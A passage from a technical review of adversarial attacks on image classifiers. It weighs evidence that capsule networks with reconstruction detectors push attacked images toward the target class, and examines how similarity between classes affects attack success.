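| CIFAR-10 | Black-box | 15.5 | 12.9 |

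An attacker with full access to the SVHN network succeeded 27 percentage points less often when also trying to evade the detectors. But in the black-box test, CC-PGD images fooled the SVHN network eight points more often than PGD images did. This would be expected if trying to evade the detectors adds real features of the target digit, since a second network would probably respond to those too. The evidence is indirect, and the rise could have other causes. On CIFAR-10, CC-PGD images did slightly worse than PGD images in the black-box test, so there is no similar sign of shared features.

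### What people saw in the house numbers

The team recruited labellers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Five people labelled each of 1,500 SVHN images, which were drawn from five sets, with attacks limited to 16/255. The labellers had no time limit, which matters because people can misread a picture at a glance that they would read correctly if they looked for longer.

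In the clearest comparison, between black-box attacks, people chose the target class for 69.7% of the images that fooled the capsule network and passed all three detectors, and for 14.3% of the PGD images that fooled a comparable CNN. The team presents the white-box results in a chart. They also write, less precisely, that people frequently chose the target class for both standard and defence-aware attacks on the capsule network.

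It is unclear whether the 69.7% of images that people labelled as the target is a share of the whole set or of only the images on which all five labellers agreed. The result would be much weaker in the second case. For example, if the labellers agreed on 200 of 300 images, 69.7% would be about 139 images, or 46% of the set.

Qin's summary for Synced favours the first reading, because it gives 70% as the share of undetected black-box attacks that people "classified unanimously" as the target. On that reading the figure is conservative, since an image that only four of the five people classified as the target would not count. The percentages are also weak evidence for this reading. If the five sets were equal in size, each held 300 images, and 69.7% and 14.3% correspond to 209 and 43 images out of 300. Two unrelated percentages would both fit a denominator of 300 only about one time in eleven.

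With 300 images in each set, sampling error would be about ±5 percentage points for the capsule network and ±4 for the CNN, so chance can't explain the gap.

### How often an attack ends in deflection

The 69.7% figure covers only images that fooled the network and passed its detectors, and most black-box attempts did not produce such an image. Black-box CC-PGD succeeded in 37.0% of attempts, and the detectors must have caught some of those images. Even if they had caught none, undetected images that people called the target would make up only about 26% of attempts (69.7% of 37.0%).

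It makes sense to judge the defence only by the images it failed to flag, since a flagged image does little harm. If 69.7% is the share of the whole set, the remaining undetected images, on which people and the network may still have disagreed, are at most about 11% of black-box attempts. That is a good result for the defence, but it applies to an attacker without access to the network's parameters.

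The same selection also makes it harder to tell which features the classifier uses. The detectors exist to remove images that don't match the predicted class. If they do this well, the remaining images will tend to look like the target class even if meaningless patterns easily fool the classifier. An attack that changes the classifier's answer is evidence about the classifier whether or not a detector later catches it.

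A good enough detector could produce most of the gap between 14.3% and 69.7% even if the two classifiers did not differ. At the study's rate, people would label about 143 of every 1,000 successful attacks on the CNN as the target class and the other 857 as something else. If a detector passed all of the 143 and a tenth of the 857, about 229 images would remain, and 62% of them would look like the target. Nobody has shown that the real detectors filter this sharply, and CC-PGD images are made to pass them, which should weaken the effect. Having people label the capsule network's detected images as well would settle whether filtering explains the gap.

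Black-box testing selects images too, because an image made using the substitute network counts only if it also fools the real one. An image that fools both is more likely to contain features that any digit classifier or person would recognise. This selection also applies to the CNN's images, so it can't explain the gap between the two percentages, but it may have raised both above what white-box attacks would give.

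The two sets also differed in the attack used. PGD only had to fool the CNN, while CC-PGD also pulled its images towards the decoder's picture of the target. Qin and colleagues, judging pictures by eye, found that R-PGD rarely made images look like the target when it attacked convolutional networks. This suggests that the attack does not fully explain the difference, although those networks were not the same as the CNN here. A fairer test would have people label PGD and CC-PGD images for both kinds of network, with the same decoder and detectors attached to each.

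The experiment also does not fully support the claim that the defence causes the attacker to produce an image of the target class. The human study shows what one attack, CC-PGD, tends to produce, and other images that pass the detectors may look quite different. CC-PGD does nothing to keep the image looking like its source. A real attacker who wanted to deceive people as well as the network would have a reason to preserve that resemblance, for example by penalising any change that led an unrelated classifier to predict the target class. If such an attack still could not pass the detectors without making the image look like the target digit, the claim would be much stronger.

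### Weaker results on photographs

The evidence for CIFAR-10 is much weaker. The team published attacked photographs that had begun to look like their target classes, but they chose the examples themselves and used a perturbation limit of 25/255, about three times the usual 8/255. They ran no human study on these photographs, and they acknowledge that attacked images do not reliably resemble the target. The examples show that deflection can happen with small colour photographs, but not how often.

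A larger perturbation budget makes it easier for an attack on any network to produce images that look like the target class. It is hard to tell how much the capsule network contributes to the resemblance without attacking an ordinary CNN at the same budget and having people label both sets of images.

Photographs are also harder for the method than digits. Changing two or three strokes may be enough to make a person see a 3, but turning a ship into a frog means changing the outline, the texture and probably the surroundings. A reconstruction that passes the detectors could be blurry enough to match the attacked photograph without showing a frog.

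### Later tests

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the SVHN study or a similar human test of capsule networks on larger photographs. The main result therefore still comes from the team that designed the defence, the attack and the study.

Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, tested the same detector against adversarial patches, which cover a small area of the picture and may change the pixels there by any amount. People can easily see such a patch, and the aim was to detect it automatically. The detector remained partly effective against an attacker who knew about it, but it tended to do worse as the datasets became more complex, from MNIST to SVHN to CIFAR-10.

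Deng and colleagues also ran into practical limits that may help explain why nobody has tried deflection on larger images. They used a newer type of capsule network and had to modify it to reach satisfactory accuracy on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Training was so slow that they stopped each run after five days, whether or not the network had finished learning.

The closest independent evidence about human judgement comes from an MNIST experiment in *Controversial stimuli* (2019), which predates the deflection study. The researchers tested networks on images designed to make two of them disagree, and measured how well each network's answers correlated with people's. On these images, the correlation was 0.566 for a capsule network with reconstruction and 0.439 for a plain capsule network. On ordinary digits, the correlations were similar, at 0.912 and 0.921. Reconstruction was therefore associated with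 better agreement on the unusual images, which fits the deflection result. But an adversarially trained network from a different model family had a correlation of 0.565 on those images, almost the same as the capsule network with reconstruction.

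## Are capsules responsible for the resemblance?

A capsule network with a reconstruction detector differs from an ordinary CNN in several ways, and evading the detector also requires a different attack. Any of these differences could make the attacked images look like the target class. The available evidence counts against routing, the most distinctive part of the capsule design, as the cause. It fits better with the combination of a decoder that can produce little except images of its own class and an attack that must produce images the decoder can reconstruct accurately. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that would cleanly separate these causes.

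### Four possible causes

Each candidate cause predicts something different:

- If capsules and routing are responsible, plain PGD should produce the resemblance on any capsule network, even one without a decoder.
- The reconstruction loss might instead shape the classifier's features during training. Plain PGD should then also be enough, and it should work on convolutional networks trained with the same loss.
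- The detector might only select images. Attacks on a capsule network would then resemble the target no more often than attacks on a CNN, but the detector would remove most of those that don't.
- If the attack's own reconstruction term is responsible, R-PGD should produce the resemblance on any network with a class-conditional decoder, and plain PGD should not. Giving the term more weight should strengthen the effect.

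The causes may also interact. For example, the reconstruction term might make an image look more like the target class only if the capsules limit what the decoder can produce.

### What the convolutional controls rule out

CNN+CR, the convolutional network with a class-conditional decoder, shares every possible cause of the resemblance with the capsule network except the capsules and routing. Qin and colleagues rarely saw the target class in adversarial images made to fool CNN+CR, so the other three possible causes together are probably not enough to produce the resemblance.

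That leaves something about the capsule network as the explanation, but not necessarily the routing. CNN+CR also lacks the squashing function, which keeps every capsule's vector shorter than one, and it scores a class by summing units instead of taking the length of a vector.

The human study in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* suggests that the attack's reconstruction term isn't the only cause of the resemblance. Participants often chose the target class even when the capsule network was attacked with plain PGD, which has no such term. However, they saw only undetected images, which made up fewer than 10% of white-box PGD attempts and may have been the few that happened to look like the target.

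In the missing experiment, people would label every successful plain PGD and R-PGD image for both CapsNet and CNN+CR, whether or not the detector flagged it. If the unfiltered PGD images resembled the target class, that would point to the capsules or their training. If the resemblance appeared only under R-PGD, the attack's reconstruction term would be the more likely cause. If it appeared only in undetected images, the detector would be selecting for it. Qin and colleagues do show some plain PGD attacks on all three networks in their appendix, but only on MNIST with a large perturbation budget of 0.3, and nobody rated the images.

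### How the decoder receives the class

Qin and colleagues also varied the decoder's input while keeping capsules in the network. The standard CapsNet gives the decoder the winning capsule's vector and leaves the slots for all other classes empty, while a variant called CapsNet All fills every slot. A third version, called DeepCaps after an earlier capsule design, passes on only the winning capsule's vector, without the empty slots. On CIFAR-10, the standard version detected R-PGD attacks best, DeepCaps did slightly worse, and CapsNet All did worst.

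CapsNet All probably has the same weakness as CNN+R, whose decoder can redraw the original image whichever class the network predicts.

The small gap between DeepCaps and the standard version may have a related explanation. With separate slots, the decoder's first layer has separate weights for each class, and the weights for the "truck" slot are trained mainly on trucks. DeepCaps uses the same weights for every class, so its decoder might turn an unusual vector from the "truck" capsule into something like a horse. This is only a guess, and the paper is unclear about the design. Its text says that DeepCaps feeds class information to the decoder "more explicitly", but the caption to the results calls the information class-independent.

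All three variants use capsules, so their ranking suggests that detection depends heavily on what the decoder receives. But the comparison measures only detection. Without attacked images from each variant, we can't tell whether better detection came with a closer resemblance to the target class.

### Fooling the classifier alone

Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked capsule networks that had no detector. They trained the networks with the reconstruction loss and matched them with CNNs of almost the same accuracy. Three of their four attacks look for a small perturbation for each image, with no fixed budget. One of these, the Carlini–Wagner attack, aimed at randomly chosen target classes. Its average perturbations had these ℓ2 norms:

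| Dataset | CNN | Capsule network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 | 1.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| SVHN | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The capsule networks needed slightly smaller perturbations on three of the four datasets. But with DeepFool, an untargeted attack, they needed larger perturbations on every dataset except CIFAR-10. Michels and colleagues concluded that neither kind of network was clearly more vulnerable.

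They also write that the perturbations from all three of these attacks on capsule networks are invisible to the human eye. If so, capsules and a reconstruction loss do not force an attacker to make an image look like the target. Only the fourth attack, which searches for one perturbation that works on many images, produced visible changes.

The claim that the perturbations are invisible is hard to believe for MNIST, where one of the three attacks had an average norm of 3.26. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel by about 30 levels out of 255, which should be visible on a black background. The claim is more plausible for CIFAR-10, which the published examples come from.

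The attacks are also designed to find the smallest change that works, which leaves little room for a recognisable picture to appear. The average SVHN perturbation had a norm of 0.60, whereas the 25/255 budget behind Qin and colleagues' pictures of 0s allows up to 5.43. A larger perturbation might have produced a recognisable 0. The study therefore shows that an attacker can fool a capsule network without making the image look much like the target class, but it can't show what the same network's gradients would produce with a larger budget.

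Michels and colleagues also tested the Carlini–Wagner images made for one kind of network on the other. Fewer than 4% made the second network choose the target class. This fits the absence of target features, because images with clear features of the target should have fooled the second network more often, although such small perturbations often fail to transfer anyway.

### Attacking the votes

Low-level capsules make predictions, called votes, for each class capsule, and routing assigns weights to these votes. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* suggests that routing obscures the gradients an attacker needs, which would make the network look more robust than it is. The paper's attack therefore targets the votes and leaves routing out of the gradient calculation.

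The results support this suspicion. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD left a capsule network with 17.3% accuracy and a comparable CNN with 0%. The vote attack reduced the capsule network's accuracy to 4.8%. On SVHN, the capsule network's accuracy was 34.8% under ordinary PGD and 8.1% under the vote attack. It still did slightly better than the CNN, but the paper does not conclude that it is more robust, because it has more parameters and a stronger attack might close the gap.

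The paper also combined the vote attack with evasion of the reconstruction detector. The table gives success rate / undetected rate, in per cent, for two versions of an untargeted PGD attack on the capsule network, both of which try to evade the detector.

| Dataset | Attack on output capsules | Attack on votes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77.2 / 57.8 | 93.4 / 67.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.7 / 78.2 | 95.6 / 86.1 |
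| SVHN | 97.8 / 94.7 | 100 / 96.8 |

In the same experiment on Fashion-MNIST, the figures for CNN+CR were 96.2/81.2. Under the stronger attack, the capsule network therefore had more undetected attacks than the convolutional network with the same kind of decoder. Part of the capsule advantage that Qin and colleagues measured was probably due to an attack that handled routing poorly.

The paper reports that some of the undetected images still looked like the target class to a human viewer, while others, such as those with a large digit or thin strokes, were hard to change. Its examples are randomly selected SVHN images with 0 as the target and a budget of about 12/255, roughly half the budget in Qin and colleagues' pictures. The paper found no obvious visual difference between attacks on the votes and attacks on the output capsules.

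This similarity is weak evidence against one explanation based on routing. If the gradients that pass through routing added the features of a 0, an attack that leaves routing out of its classification step should have produced different pictures. But the judgement is again the researchers' own, and there are no CNN images for comparison. The weight the attack gives to the reconstruction error also varies across the rows of pictures. This could have tested the fourth explanation directly, but the paper doesn't report whether more weight produced more resemblance.

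### Which parts of a capsule network matter?

Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, removed or replaced the parts of a capsule network one at a time. Their study covers three abilities: recognising digits after geometric distortion, recognising two overlapping digits, and representing properties such as rotation compactly. They left out adversarial robustness because the contest between attacks and defences makes firm conclusions difficult.

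Robustness to affine transformations was an early selling point for capsules. Sabour and colleagues trained networks on digits that were only shifted around the image, then tested them on digits that were also rotated, sheared or scaled. Their capsule network reached 79% accuracy and their CNN 66%. Gu and colleagues found that a simple CNN reached 94% once it averaged its features over the whole image, with fewer than half as many parameters as the capsule network.

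The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each component added or removed. The two columns start from different capsule networks because, for the distorted digits, Gu and colleagues used a simplified one without routing.

| Component | Distorted digits | Overlapping digits |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | −3.5 | +3.2 |
| Separate vote matrices for each low-level capsule | −13.1 | +6.8 |
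| Squashing function | +13.1 | +6.0 |
| Class-conditional reconstruction loss | +0.1 | +3.1 |
| Margin loss instead of cross-entropy | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Only the squashing function helped substantially in both tests. Routing hurt performance on distorted digits, which agrees with the finding in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) that routing contributed nothing to that kind of robustness. Every component helped with overlapping digits, but a CNN with larger filters still did better than the capsule network, at 97.1% against 95.2%.

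The third test bears most directly on the resemblance, because it concerns the vector that the decoder receives. Gu and colleagues transformed a digit gradually, for example by rotating it, and measured how the change was distributed over the numbers in the vector. Their score is zero if every number varies equally and highest if only one varies. For vertical shifts the scores were:

- 0.0009 for a CNN whose decoder receives the whole layer;
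- 0.0032 for a CNN with a class-conditional decoder, built like CNN+CR;
- 0.3192 for the same network with squashing added and vector length as the class score;
- 0.0464 for the full capsule network.

The network with squashing is equivalent to a capsule network without routing, and it beat the full capsule network on all six properties tested. Even its best score was low, since the maximum for a vector of 16 numbers is about 2.8 (with natural logarithms). But the comparison suggests that the class-conditional decoder and the squashing function produce the orderly representation and routing makes it less orderly.

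Squashing might therefore explain why Qin and colleagues saw more resemblance with CapsNet than with CNN+CR. Squashing limits the vectors an attacker can use to steer the decoder. The units in CNN+CR have no such limit, so an attacker may more easily find values for the wrong class's units that reproduce the original image. Nobody seems to have tested this. One could test it directly by running R-PGD on the squashed network without routing and asking people to label the results.

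The network in the deflection study may come close to that design. Its published specifications give the "number of dynamic routing" as 1. If this means one iteration, as seems likely, the network combines the votes with equal starting weights and never adjusts those weights for agreement. The strongest human evidence for target resemblance would then come from a capsule network that did no routing by agreement.

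### Resemblance without capsules

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) presents a classifier without capsules whose adversarial images also come to look more like another class. The analysis-by-synthesis model (ABS) has a separate generative model for each digit, trained only on images of that digit. To classify an image, ABS searches each generative model for the picture that best explains the image, then chooses the digit whose picture explains it best.

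In simplified form, the score for class c is

ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z) ]

Here z is a short list of numbers that describes a digit, G_c(z) is the picture that the model for class c generates from it, and σ is a constant. The first term measures how badly the picture fits the image. The second, K(z), penalises descriptions far from those typical for the model, which makes it harder for the "0" model to match a 3 by generating a strange picture.

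This has a direct consequence for attacks. Let r_y be the best picture from the source class's model and r_t the best one from the target's. A small perturbation δ changes the difference between the two scores, ℓ_t − ℓ_y, by approximately

δ · (r_t − r_y) / σ²

A pixel change therefore helps the attacker only where the two pictures differ. To turn a 4 into a 9, the attacker closes the gap at the top of the 4, because the best 9 is bright there and the best 4 is dark. Random speckle has almost no effect because its bright and dark changes largely cancel in the sum.

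The decoder's reconstruction in a capsule network matters only to an attacker who is trying to evade the detector. ABS chooses the class by comparing the image with each class's reconstruction, so even an attacker who faces no detector has to make the image fit the target class's reconstruction better than the source class's.

The published images fit this account. ABS classified 99.0% of clean MNIST digits correctly. The smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each test digit had a median ℓ2 norm of 2.3, compared with 1.1 for an ordinary CNN. Schott and colleagues showed these perturbations for one randomly chosen digit from each class. They describe the ABS results as close to the point where a person would be torn between two digits, and the CNN results as almost imperceptible. The ABS images tend to look like something between two digits because the attacks keep the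 perturbation as small as possible.

As with most of the capsule pictures, these descriptions come from the researchers themselves, without ratings from other people. One of their attacks moves the image straight towards the target model's picture, which would itself create a resemblance. But this attack alone gave a median norm of 2.7, so other attacks must often have found the smaller perturbations.

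In the same study, some adversarial images for a nearest-neighbour classifier also blended two digits, even though this classifier learns no features and just gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Comparing an image with examples of each class can evidently be enough to produce some resemblance, at least on MNIST. Photographs are harder for this approach, and in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

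## Does similarity between source and target class affect attack success?

Besides the pictures of house numbers, Qin and colleagues cited which attacks succeed as evidence that capsule networks use human-like features. People are more likely to mistake a shirt for a T-shirt than a bag for a sweater, so a network that relies on the features people use should be easier to fool when the source and target classes look alike. Qin and colleagues reported this pattern for their capsule network but not for their two convolutional networks. However, attacks on the convolutional networks succeeded so often that there was less room for a pattern to show, which weakens the comparison. Attack success on ordinary CNNs also depends on similarity when the attack is weak enough.

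### Success rates for each pair of classes

Qin and colleagues ran targeted R-PGD, the attack that also tries to evade the reconstruction detector, on Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 25/255. For each network, they plotted how often the attack turned each of the ten classes into each of the other nine. The success rate varies greatly between pairs of classes for CapsNet and much less for CNN+CR and CNN+R. They write that success against CapsNet is "highly related to the visual similarity of the classes".

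They judged that similarity by eye, and the paper gives no similarity scores, no success rates for individual pairs and no correlation between the two. Success can differ between pairs for reasons other than similarity, since some source classes are easy to attack whatever the target and some targets are easy to reach from any source. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019), which fools a CIFAR-10 network by drawing scratches on the image, found deer the easiest class to attack and cars and trucks the hardest. If attacks on shirts succeed 80% of the time on average, an 85% success rate from shirt to T-shirt is little evidence that similarity helped. To isolate the effect of similarity, one would first have to adjust for each class's average success rate as a source and as a target.

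The grid also counts every attack that fooled the classifier, including those the detector would catch. The paper doesn't include a grid for plain PGD, but on Fashion-MNIST plain PGD fooled CapsNet about as often as R-PGD did, so its grid might look much the same. That would suggest that the classifier alone produces the pattern.

### A ceiling on the variation

Suppose the average success rate over all source-target pairs is p. Each pair's rate r lies between 0 and 1, so r² is at most r, and the variance across pairs (the average of r² minus p²) is at most p − p². The standard deviation is therefore at most √(p(1 − p)), and it equals this limit only if attacks on each pair either always succeed or always fail.

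The next table applies this limit to the average success rates of targeted R-PGD on Fashion-MNIST. Qin and colleagues measured these averages at a budget of 0.1, which is almost the same as 25/255. CNN+CR has two rows because the paper gives two figures for it. The lower one is probably correct.

| Network | Average success | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 53.7% | 0.50 |
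| CNN+CR (appendix) | 78.1% | 0.41 |
| CNN+CR (main text) | 89.8% | 0.30 |
| CNN+R | 94.6% | 0.23 |

CNN+R could have shown less than half of CapsNet's maximum spread in success rates. CNN+CR, with an overall success rate of 78.1%, could have shown about four-fifths of it, so this limit on spread doesn't alone explain why its boxes look so even.

But high success rates also shrink the differences between pairs well before they reach 100%. Suppose that in two networks, the odds of success for a typical pair are multiplied by about 7.4 if the classes look alike and divided by the same amount if they don't. If a typical pair has a 50% success rate in the first network, similar pairs have a rate of 88% and dissimilar pairs 12%. If a typical pair has a 95% success rate in the second network, those rates are 99% and 72%. The gap is 76 points in the first network and 27 in the second, although similarity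 has the same effect on the odds in both.

In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) attacked three ordinary ImageNet CNNs. For each source class, they targeted the most similar and the least similar of the other classes. The table gives targeted success rates for one of the networks, EfficientNetV2-B0, with similarity taken from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy.

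| Attack | Most similar target | Least similar target |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 30% | 4% |
| Fast gradient method (one step) | 27% | 2% |
| SPSA (estimates gradients from outputs) | 22% | 2% |
| Momentum iterative method | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 100% | 100% |

Filus and Cruz-Duarte ran the first three attacks in weak forms, which succeeded at least seven times as often on similar targets as on dissimilar ones. The two strong attacks always succeeded, so the PGD row alone shows no effect of similarity on this network.

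A fair test of Qin and colleagues' claim would lower the perturbation budget for each CNN until its average success rate was also about 54%, then compare how much the rates vary across pairs. Raising the budget for CapsNet would also equalise the averages, but it would push the success rates of all three networks towards the 100% ceiling. Another option is to record the size of the smallest successful perturbation for each pair, which has no such ceiling. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* comes close to this by reporting results for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target.

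That paper also points out that if a classifier is only 80% accurate, the easiest-target attack needs no perturbation for 20% of images. All three Fashion-MNIST networks misclassify more than 9% of clean images, and Qin and colleagues' definition of success doesn't exclude these images. Some shirts may therefore count as successful attacks towards "T-shirt" without any perturbation. A fair test should leave out images that the network already misclassifies.

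### What makes two classes similar?

Qin and colleagues write about visual similarity, while the table above uses similarity of meaning. Studies in this area use at least three measures:

- **Visual similarity** is how alike the members of two classes look. Asking people to compare pictures measures it most directly. Researchers more often use a substitute, such as the distance between the two classes in a network's features.
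- **Semantic similarity** is how close two classes are in meaning. The Wu–Palmer score takes the most specific WordNet category that contains both classes, doubles its depth in the hierarchy and divides by the sum of the two classes' depths. Two classes at depth 8 that share a category at depth 6 score 12/16, or 0.75. Another method compares the numerical representations that a language model such as BERT, or an image-and-text model such as CLIP, gives to the class names.
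- **The model's own confusions** are the wrong classes to which it gives high scores on clean images. A table of its errors shows them for whole classes, and a ranking of its scores shows them for a single image.

*Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) gives the example of a soccer ball and a football helmet, which look alike but are far apart in WordNet. It found that visual and semantic similarity gave similar neighbours for "Egyptian cat" but very different ones for "mushroom" and "red wine". Its measure of visual similarity comes from a trained network's outputs, so it partly reflects which classes that network confuses. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) also takes its visual similarities from a CNN.

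*Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) compared five WordNet measures of similarity with five visual ones. The semantic and visual measures were related, but the visual measures agreed less with each other than the semantic ones did. A claim about visual similarity therefore depends heavily on how it is measured. For a claim about human features, people should judge the similarity, because a measure taken from a network can only show that networks agree with each other.

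A model may confuse two classes that are similar in neither appearance nor meaning. Filus and Cruz-Duarte warn that its confusions can depend on other objects in the picture or on the background. For example, if a dog is lying on a sofa, the model's second choice may be "sofa".

### Where attacks on ordinary networks end up

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied seven ordinary networks (five CNNs and two vision transformers), using only images that all seven classified correctly. They perturbed each image to make one network assign it a chosen class, then tested the perturbed image on another network. When the second network misclassified it, the wrong class was among that network's five highest-scoring classes for the clean image 71% of the time (a count in the paper's text gives 75%). One of those five is the correct class, so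 a class picked at random from the 999 wrong ones would be among the other four 0.4% of the time.

They also checked how often the wrong class belonged to the same WordNet group as the source class. The chance column below shows how often this would happen if the wrong class were chosen at random.

| Source group | Classes in group | Same group | Same group by chance | Among the clean top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
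| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Crustacean | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% | 80.1% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

Attacks almost never caused the network to classify images of mechanisms as other mechanisms, presumably because WordNet groups these objects by function and they don't look alike. Most of the images did end up in a class that the network had ranked highly for the clean image. For this group, the network's confusions therefore predict the outcome well, while the WordNet hierarchy doesn't help predict it.

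A simple calculation explains why an untargeted attack drifts towards such classes. Let z be the network's last layer of features for an image, w_c the weights for class c, and p_c the score for class c after the usual softmax. For an image of class y, the gradient of the loss with respect to z is

Σ over c ≠ y of p_c · (w_c − w_y)

Each step of the attack combines directions towards all the wrong classes, weighting each direction by that class's current score. Suppose a network gives a picture of a dog 0.90 for "dog", 0.08 for "cat" and 0.0025 for each of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. The "cat" direction gets 32 times the weight of any other. As the score for "cat" rises, the "cat" direction makes up a larger share of the next step.

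*Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (Hou, Han and Li, 2022) makes this argument with a slightly different formula, without the w_y term. In its experiment, untargeted PGD made an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classify almost half of the dogs as cats and over 40% of the cats as dogs. If the errors were split evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would get about 11%.

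Targeted attacks also work more easily between similar classes when the attacker can change only a little of the image. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) let the attacker change only one pixel. On one CNN, the attack often turned images of class 5 into class 3 but hardly ever into class 8. If the numbers follow CIFAR-10's usual order, these classes are dog, cat and ship. *Scratch that!* suggests that its attack needed fewer queries to the network when the two classes were similar, but the WordNet distance between them did not explain the results well.

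In transferred attacks, which source classes work best depends on the target class. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) describes attacks in which the substitute network has no label for the target class. The attacker aims at a related class instead, for example "lizard" to make another network classify the image as "snake". Some source classes worked much better than others, but the best ones for "snake" were not the best ones for "beetle".

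The newest evidence concerns models that take both images and text. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks on 12 of them, including GPT-5.5. On all 12, the average CLIP similarity between source and target images was higher for successful attacks than for failed ones. The differences were small, and according to the paper, sorting attacks by outcome afterwards can't show that similarity caused the success.

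### Adversarially trained networks

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, trained networks adversarially on six datasets and recorded how they misclassified attacked images. The errors were roughly symmetrical. If attacks often made a network mistake one class for another, they also often caused the reverse mistake. On SVHN, 6s and 8s were easily mistaken for each other. On CIFAR-10, animals were mostly mistaken for other animals, and cats and dogs were confused especially often. On STL-10, whose classes are similar to CIFAR-10's, dogs and trucks were almost never mistaken for each other.

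Classes with close neighbours also tend to be less robust. Under PGD, one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Tian and colleagues tested kept 71.6% accuracy on automobiles but only 25.3% on cats. Cats may simply be hard to recognise, or the other classes may make them hard to recognise. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one robust network on cats and four other animal classes, and another on cats and four non-animal classes. Cats were the least robust of the five classes in the first network and the most robust in the second. The cat images were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the other four classes, either directly or through the features each network learned.

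Shared features are a likely reason. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) gives the example of wheels, which a network can use as evidence for both automobiles and trucks. It also finds that networks tend to stop using these features late in adversarial training when the training budget is large. How strongly a network links two classes therefore depends on its training as well as on how the classes look.

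Other factors can outweigh similarity. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) tested networks that label land cover from images with many wavelength bands. In one dataset, the networks mistook several classes for the same class, "Meadows". From similarity alone, we would expect them to mistake different classes for different neighbours. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that when some classes are much rarer than others, attacks often push images from rare classes into nearby common ones. Fashion-MNIST has equal numbers of each class, so rarity can't explain the CapsNet grid.

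### Human features or nearby boundaries?

We would expect attack success to depend on similarity in a network that uses human features, but also in many networks that don't. Lee and colleagues analyze a linear classifier on two classes of random points, one scattered around (η, …, η) and the other, less widely, around (−αη, …, −αη). They prove that raising α, which moves the classes apart, lowers the error rate on the more scattered class, both with and without an attack. Closer classes are therefore easier to confuse here, even though the points are only lists of random numbers with nothing for a person to see.

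Similarity between the source and target class can make an attack easier or harder, even for a linear classifier. Similar classes tend to have closer scores, which leaves the attacker a smaller gap to close, but their weights also tend to be more alike, so each pixel change narrows the gap less. Experiments have to show which effect is stronger.

Attack success always depends on where the network's boundaries are, so Qin and colleagues' inference requires an explanation of why the boundary between shirts and T-shirts is close to the images. The network may tell the two classes apart by sleeves and collars, as people do, and these may differ only slightly. Or the classes may have similar brightness and outlines on average, in which case a network that ignores sleeves would also confuse them. In photographs, the background may also contribute. Tian and colleagues made their most vulnerable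 class more robust just by changing the background of the images, which suggests that some of the confusion had little to do with the animals themselves.

To separate these explanations, researchers need pairs of classes for which the explanations predict different results. Airplanes and ships in CIFAR-10 often appear against blue sky or water, but few people would say the objects look alike. If a network is easy to push from "airplane" to "ship" only when the airplanes appear against those backgrounds, the similarity that matters is in the background. If success instead followed people's ratings of how similar the objects alone look, whatever the background, that would favour human-like features. The ratings would also have to predict success better for CapsNet than for a CNN with the same average success rate, since ordinary networks already show some dependence on similarity.

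Researchers could also restrict which parts of the image the attacker can change. A pullover differs from a T-shirt mainly in its sleeves. If the network uses the sleeves as people do, attacks restricted to the sleeves should succeed far more often than attacks restricted to an equal number of pixels on the chest, with the same limit on how much each pixel can change. If both succeed equally often, the two classes are close in the network for a reason other than the one a person would give.

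## Why do attacks on adversarially trained networks resemble the target class?

After adversarial training, attacks on an ordinary convolutional network can make images resemble the target class, even without capsules, a decoder or a detector. The usual explanation is that this training stops the network from relying on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. The attacker then has to change patterns that differ strongly between classes, and people can often see those changes.

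### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. One feature might measure how furry an image looks, and another might add up faint pixel patterns that nobody would notice. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if its sign tends to match the label:

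E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true under the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images but does not do so reliably under adversarial perturbation. Standard training does not distinguish such features from robust ones, because both reduce the loss on clean images.

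Neither definition refers to people. Whether a feature is robust depends on the norm and the perturbation budget, and people could still ignore a robust feature.

### A worked example

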